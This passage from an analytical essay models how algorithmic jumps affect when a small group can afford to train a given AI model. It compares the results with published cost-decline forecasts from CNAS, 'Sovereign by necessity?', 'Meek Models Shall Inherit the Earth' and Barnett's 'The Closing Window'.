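The second term is the time saved. For a tenfold jump on the middle trend, it is 2.30 ÷ 1.36, or 1.7 years. The same jump saves more time on a slower trend, because ordinary progress would have taken longer to achieve as much. A twofold jump saves a year on the slowest trend in the table but only three months on the fastest.

A jump that cuts the cost by a factor of *J* shortens the wait by a fraction ln *J* ÷ ln(*P*/*B*), where *P* is the model's cost and *B* is the budget. This fraction does not depend on how fast the cost otherwise declines. A tenfold jump halves the wait if the model costs a hundred times the budget, and shortens it by a third if the model costs a thousand times the budget.

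The exact timing of a jump often doesn't affect when a small group can afford the model. On the middle trend, a tenfold jump at any time in the first 1.7 years makes the model affordable at 1.7 years. Between 1.7 and 3.4 years, the model costs less than ten times the group's budget, so a jump makes it affordable at once. After 3.4 years, the group can afford the model without a jump. A jump helps the group only once it can use the new method, which may be long after the discovery. If a company discovers a tenfold improvement today and it leaks after 2.5 years, the group can afford the model 0.9 years earlier, compared with 1.7 years earlier if it could use the method immediately.

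### Jumps that are already in the trend

The average of 3x a year already includes the Transformer, and if jumps supplied part of that average, progress between jumps must have been slower than 3x a year. A forecaster who expects a tenfold jump at some point and subtracts 1.7 years from the smooth forecast of 3.4 years is therefore double counting, as described earlier.

A simple model keeps the 3x average but assumes that half of the gain, measured in logarithms, comes from tenfold jumps. It also assumes that the jumps arrive at random, with the same chance every year, and that the group can use them immediately.

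The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. Steady progress contributes half of that, 0.55 a year, which is a factor of e^0.55, or 1.73x a year. Jumps supply the other 0.55. Each tenfold jump contributes ln 10, or 2.30, so jumps must arrive on average once every 2.30 ÷ 0.55 = 4.2 years.

Between jumps, better hardware and steady progress together cut the cost by 1.3 × 1.73 = 2.25x a year. Without any jump, the $100 million model reaches $1 million after

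ln 100 ÷ ln 2.25 = 5.7 years

The chance that no jump arrives in that time is e^(−5.7/4.2), or 26%.

If one jump comes early, steady progress only has to cut the cost by the remaining factor of ten, which takes ln 10 ÷ ln 2.25 = 2.8 years. The chance of at least one jump in 2.8 years is 1 − e^(−2.8/4.2), or 49%. A second jump in that period would make the model affordable even sooner.

| Jumps | When the model becomes affordable | Chance |
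|---|---|---|
| Two or more within 2.8 years | On the day of the second jump | 15% |
| Exactly one within 2.8 years | After 2.8 years | 34% |
| None within 2.8 years, but one before 5.7 years | On the day of that jump | 25% |
| None within 5.7 years | After 5.7 years | 26% |

The average wait is 3.7 years, slightly longer than the smooth forecast of 3.4, because a jump often cuts the cost to well below the budget, which is further than the group needed. The median wait is 2.9 years. On these assumptions, jumps make the date much less certain but do not bring it forward on average.

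The forecaster who subtracted 1.7 years expected the model to be affordable after 1.7 years. In the jump model, the chance of that is only about 6%, because that would require two jumps in quick succession. With one early jump, the model becomes affordable after 2.8 years.

If a tenfold jump happens today, the average wait in the model falls from 3.73 years to 2.06, a difference of about 1.7 years. A forecaster should therefore move the date 1.7 years earlier once such a jump has happened, but should not subtract anything in advance for jumps that come at their usual rate.

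The size of the jumps matters even if their total contribution stays the same. In the next table, jumps again account for half of the 3x average, so larger jumps have to be rarer.

| Size of each jump | Average time between jumps | Chance the model is affordable within one year | Chance it is still unaffordable after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 2.9 years | Under 1% | 18% |
| 10x | 4.2 years | 2% | 30% |
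| 100x | 8.4 years | 11% | 55% |

If hundredfold jumps were rare, an observer would most likely see several years without one and might conclude that the smooth forecast had been too alarming. But the chance of a jump the following year would be the same as before.

The assumption that jumps supply half of the gain is a compromise between conflicting evidence. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, two changes supplied 88% of the logarithmic gain from 2012 to 2023. The rest comes to 2.6x in eleven years, or about 9% a year. If steady progress continued at only that rate and there were no more large changes, the cost of the $100 million model would take about 13 years to fall to $1 million. However, the reconstruction leaves out better data, and its largest component is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The NanoGPT speedrun suggests that jumps supply less of the gain, since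 none of its improvements reached 1.5x, but it also excludes several possible sources of large gains.

Two past jumps, the Transformer and reasoning training, have each been estimated at about tenfold. They came seven years apart, but two events are too few to reliably estimate how often such jumps occur. The chance per year may also change, for example if the easiest discoveries run out or if AI systems take over much of the research.

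### Which scale of compute determines the gain?

For a scale-dependent innovation, *J* depends on the amount of compute. The right value for the formula is the gain *f*(*C*) defined earlier, where *C* is the compute that the target model needed under the old method, not the compute used in the experiment that measured the gain or in the group's usual training runs.

Suppose researchers measure a tenfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the gain doubles with every tenfold rise in compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, which is five tenfold steps higher, the gain is 10 × 2⁵ = 320x. A target model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP under the old method then needs 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. At the mid-range prices used earlier, the cost falls from $22 million to about $70,000. A forecaster who assumed the gain stayed tenfold would expect a cost of $2.2 million.

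If the cost of training falls by 3.9x a year, a gain of 320x equals 4.2 years of progress, and a gain of 10x equals only 1.7. The extrapolation to 320x is useful even if it is somewhat off. It assumes that the gain doubles with every tenfold rise in compute. If the gain grew by 1.8x or 2.2x instead, it would reach 190x or 515x at 10²⁵ FLOP. Those gains differ by a factor of 2.7, but they equal 3.9 and 4.6 years of progress, a difference of about nine months. Assuming that the gain stays at 10x would cause a larger error, of about 2.5 years.

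Gains that shrink with scale cause the opposite error. Patel and Han measured a 12.0x gain from better data at 10¹⁹ FLOP and doubted that it would carry over to large runs. If the gain shrank by a fifth with every tenfold rise in compute, a rate invented for illustration, about 3x would remain at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gain more from new algorithms than small ones. This is true if each developer uses the same amount of compute as before and the gain is measured by how much its model improves. With the new method in the example, a group that uses 10²⁰ FLOP gets the performance that used to take 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, 27 times as much. If the gain kept growing in the same way, a developer that uses 10²⁵ FLOP would get the performance that used to take 3.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 3,800 times as much.

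The affordability date is defined for a fixed model, and the gain for that model is the same for everybody. A group with $1 million can buy about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP at the mid-range prices. The 10²⁵ FLOP model cost far more than that under the old method, and on the middle trend the group would have waited 2.3 years to afford it. With the new method, it can train the model immediately and have money left over. The group benefits from the 320x gain even though it never trains anything at 10²⁵ FLOP.

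Small developers gain less from this innovation when the target model takes little compute to train. If a specialised biological model needed only 10²⁰ FLOP before it, the innovation would cut that compute tenfold rather than 320-fold.

The yearly rate can also depend on the target's scale. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues averages 2.1x a year at the 2023 budget, whereas the 20x in a decade mentioned earlier for 10¹⁶ FLOP is only 1.35x a year. A forecaster needs a rate measured near the target's scale, but most published forecasts apply one rate to every model.

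### Published forecasts

Paul Scharre's 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, gives the most explicit dates. He started from an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million in 2022. He assumed that hardware performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years and that better algorithms halve the compute needed every 8.4 months. These rates equal yearly improvements of 1.39x and 2.69x, which together cut the cost by 3.7x a year. At that pace, training a model equivalent to GPT-4 would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026.

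The figure for 2024 was roughly right. In December of that year, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, which outperformed GPT-4, at $5.6 million. The figure for 2026 is harder to check, because developers have little reason to spend money on retraining a model as weak as GPT-4. It also assumes that cheaper hardware cuts the cost almost fourfold. Scharre's starting figures imply 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2022, nearly the same as a dollar buys at the mid-range rental prices used here. Different accounting may partly explain the similarity, but a group renting chips at those prices would get little of the expected saving from hardware. If only algorithmic progress lowered the cost, training the equivalent of GPT-4 would cost about $950,000 in 2026.

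CNAS also projected costs for later generations of leading models. The next table shows the formula's results for CNAS's starting costs and rates, with a budget of $1 million. The last column adds a tenfold jump to those already in the trend.

| Year of the leading model | Projected cost | Years until it costs $1 million | Years with an extra tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50 million | 3.0 | 1.2 |
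| 2024 | $300 million | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 2028 | $9 billion | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| 2030 | $50 billion | 8.2 | 6.5 |

Each generation of models takes longer than the last to become affordable because it starts from a higher cost. A tenfold jump shortens each wait by 1.7 years, which is more than half of the wait for the 2022 model but only about a fifth for the 2030 model. If a dangerous capability first appears in a very expensive model, even a jump of this size leaves several years of warning. The executive summary rounds the decline to a factor of 1,000 in five years, although the stated rates give about 740.

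Scharre assumed "no discontinuous progress" in spending, hardware or algorithms, and warned that this could prove wrong. His uncertainty range allows for different constant rates, with required compute halving every 5.3 to 13 months and hardware doubling every 1.6 to 2.9 years. The wait for the 2022 model is 2.0 years if both rates are at the fast end and 4.5 years if both are at the slow end. This kind of range starts narrow and widens over time, because a small error in the rate takes years to build up. Jumps add uncertainty from the first day. For example, a forecast that the cost will fall 3.7x next year, give or take a factor of two, does not allow for a tenfold fall next month.

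The forecast also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of computing budgets. CNAS considers why the rate might change if budgets grew more slowly. Researchers might put more effort into algorithms, which would make costs fall faster. But recent progress may depend on growing budgets, in which case it would slow too. Scale-dependent gains could cause this, although the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues came after the forecast. Growing secrecy at leading companies could have a similar effect for outsiders, who would see less of the progress that still occurs.

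Export controls cut some actors off from new chips, so they have to rely on better algorithms. If algorithms alone cut training costs by 2.69x a year, the cost of the $50 million model takes 4.0 years to fall to $1 million instead of 3.0. A sudden tenfold drop in cost saves these actors 2.3 years instead of 1.7, so they would benefit more than actors who can buy the latest chips.

A small group may not have to wait for its own affordability date. As CNAS points out, a model spreads quickly once somebody willing to publish the weights can afford to train it. An open equivalent of GPT-3 appeared 14 months after the original, and one of GPT-3.5 after seven months. If a developer with $10 million is willing to publish, the weights could be public 1.7 years before a group with $1 million could afford the training run. A jump brings both dates forward by the same amount.

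*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper about national AI capability and export controls, gives a later, less aggressive estimate. It puts the cost of matching a 2023 model that took tens of millions of dollars to train at between $1 million and $10 million in 2026. It cites a halving of the compute needed every eight months, which is a 22.6-fold reduction over three years. At that rate, matching a $50 million model would cost $2.2 million. The paper adds that hardware improvements compound the effect. At the rate in the CNAS forecast, they would reduce the cost to about $0.8 million, so the published range seems to include little or no hardware improvement.

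The paper concludes that "a determined state can always build last year's model". By the formula, a cost that halves every eight months falls by a factor of 2.8 in a year, so this is true only of a state that can spend at least about a third as much as the leader did. A state with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be 4.4 years behind if only better algorithms lowered the cost. The paper's estimate projects a smooth decline, with no separate allowance for jumps.

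*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) forecasts a gap in performance instead of a date. It compares the leading model, whose budget keeps growing, with a "meek" model trained on a fixed budget. Each year, the effective compute that the fixed budget buys is multiplied by a hardware rate and a constant algorithmic rate of 2.8x. The leader pulls ahead at first, but extra compute lowers the loss by less and less, so the gap eventually narrows. The paper mentions the Transformer as an example of algorithmic progress, but its equation spreads all such gains evenly over time.

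If both developers in that comparison adopt a new method that causes a jump, a constant tenfold gain in effective compute, each model's distance from the lowest possible loss shrinks by 19%, and so does the gap between them. This calculation uses the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for modern Transformers. If only the leader has the method, the gap widens.

Pilz and colleagues describe the decline in cost without giving dates. They draw two curves of performance against investment, one for an earlier time and one for a later time, and say that they are making no claim about the slopes. The curves are equally compatible with a smooth decline or a jump. The framework shows who gains access as the cost falls, but a forecaster has to supply the rate of decline.

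In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks when governments would lose the ability to restrain AI development. He argues that control through computing hardware would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He gives no date for this, but the formula can provide a rough one from the rates he cites, at which the compute needed falls by 3x to 60x a year. A chip like the H800 running at a quarter of its peak speed does about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations in a year, and a consumer card would do fewer. For one such chip to train a model in a year that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute needed would have to fall by a factor of about 1,300, which takes 6.5 years at 3x a year and 1.7 years at 60x.

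Barnett treats new, dramatically more efficient kinds of AI as a separate and more speculative route to the same outcome, while acknowledging a spectrum between them and ordinary progress. Separating the two makes double counting less likely, if the ordinary trend does not already include such changes. The separate route could also matter far more than the choice of rate, since a thousandfold gain like the one Byrnes expects would remove 6.3 of the 6.5 years at once.
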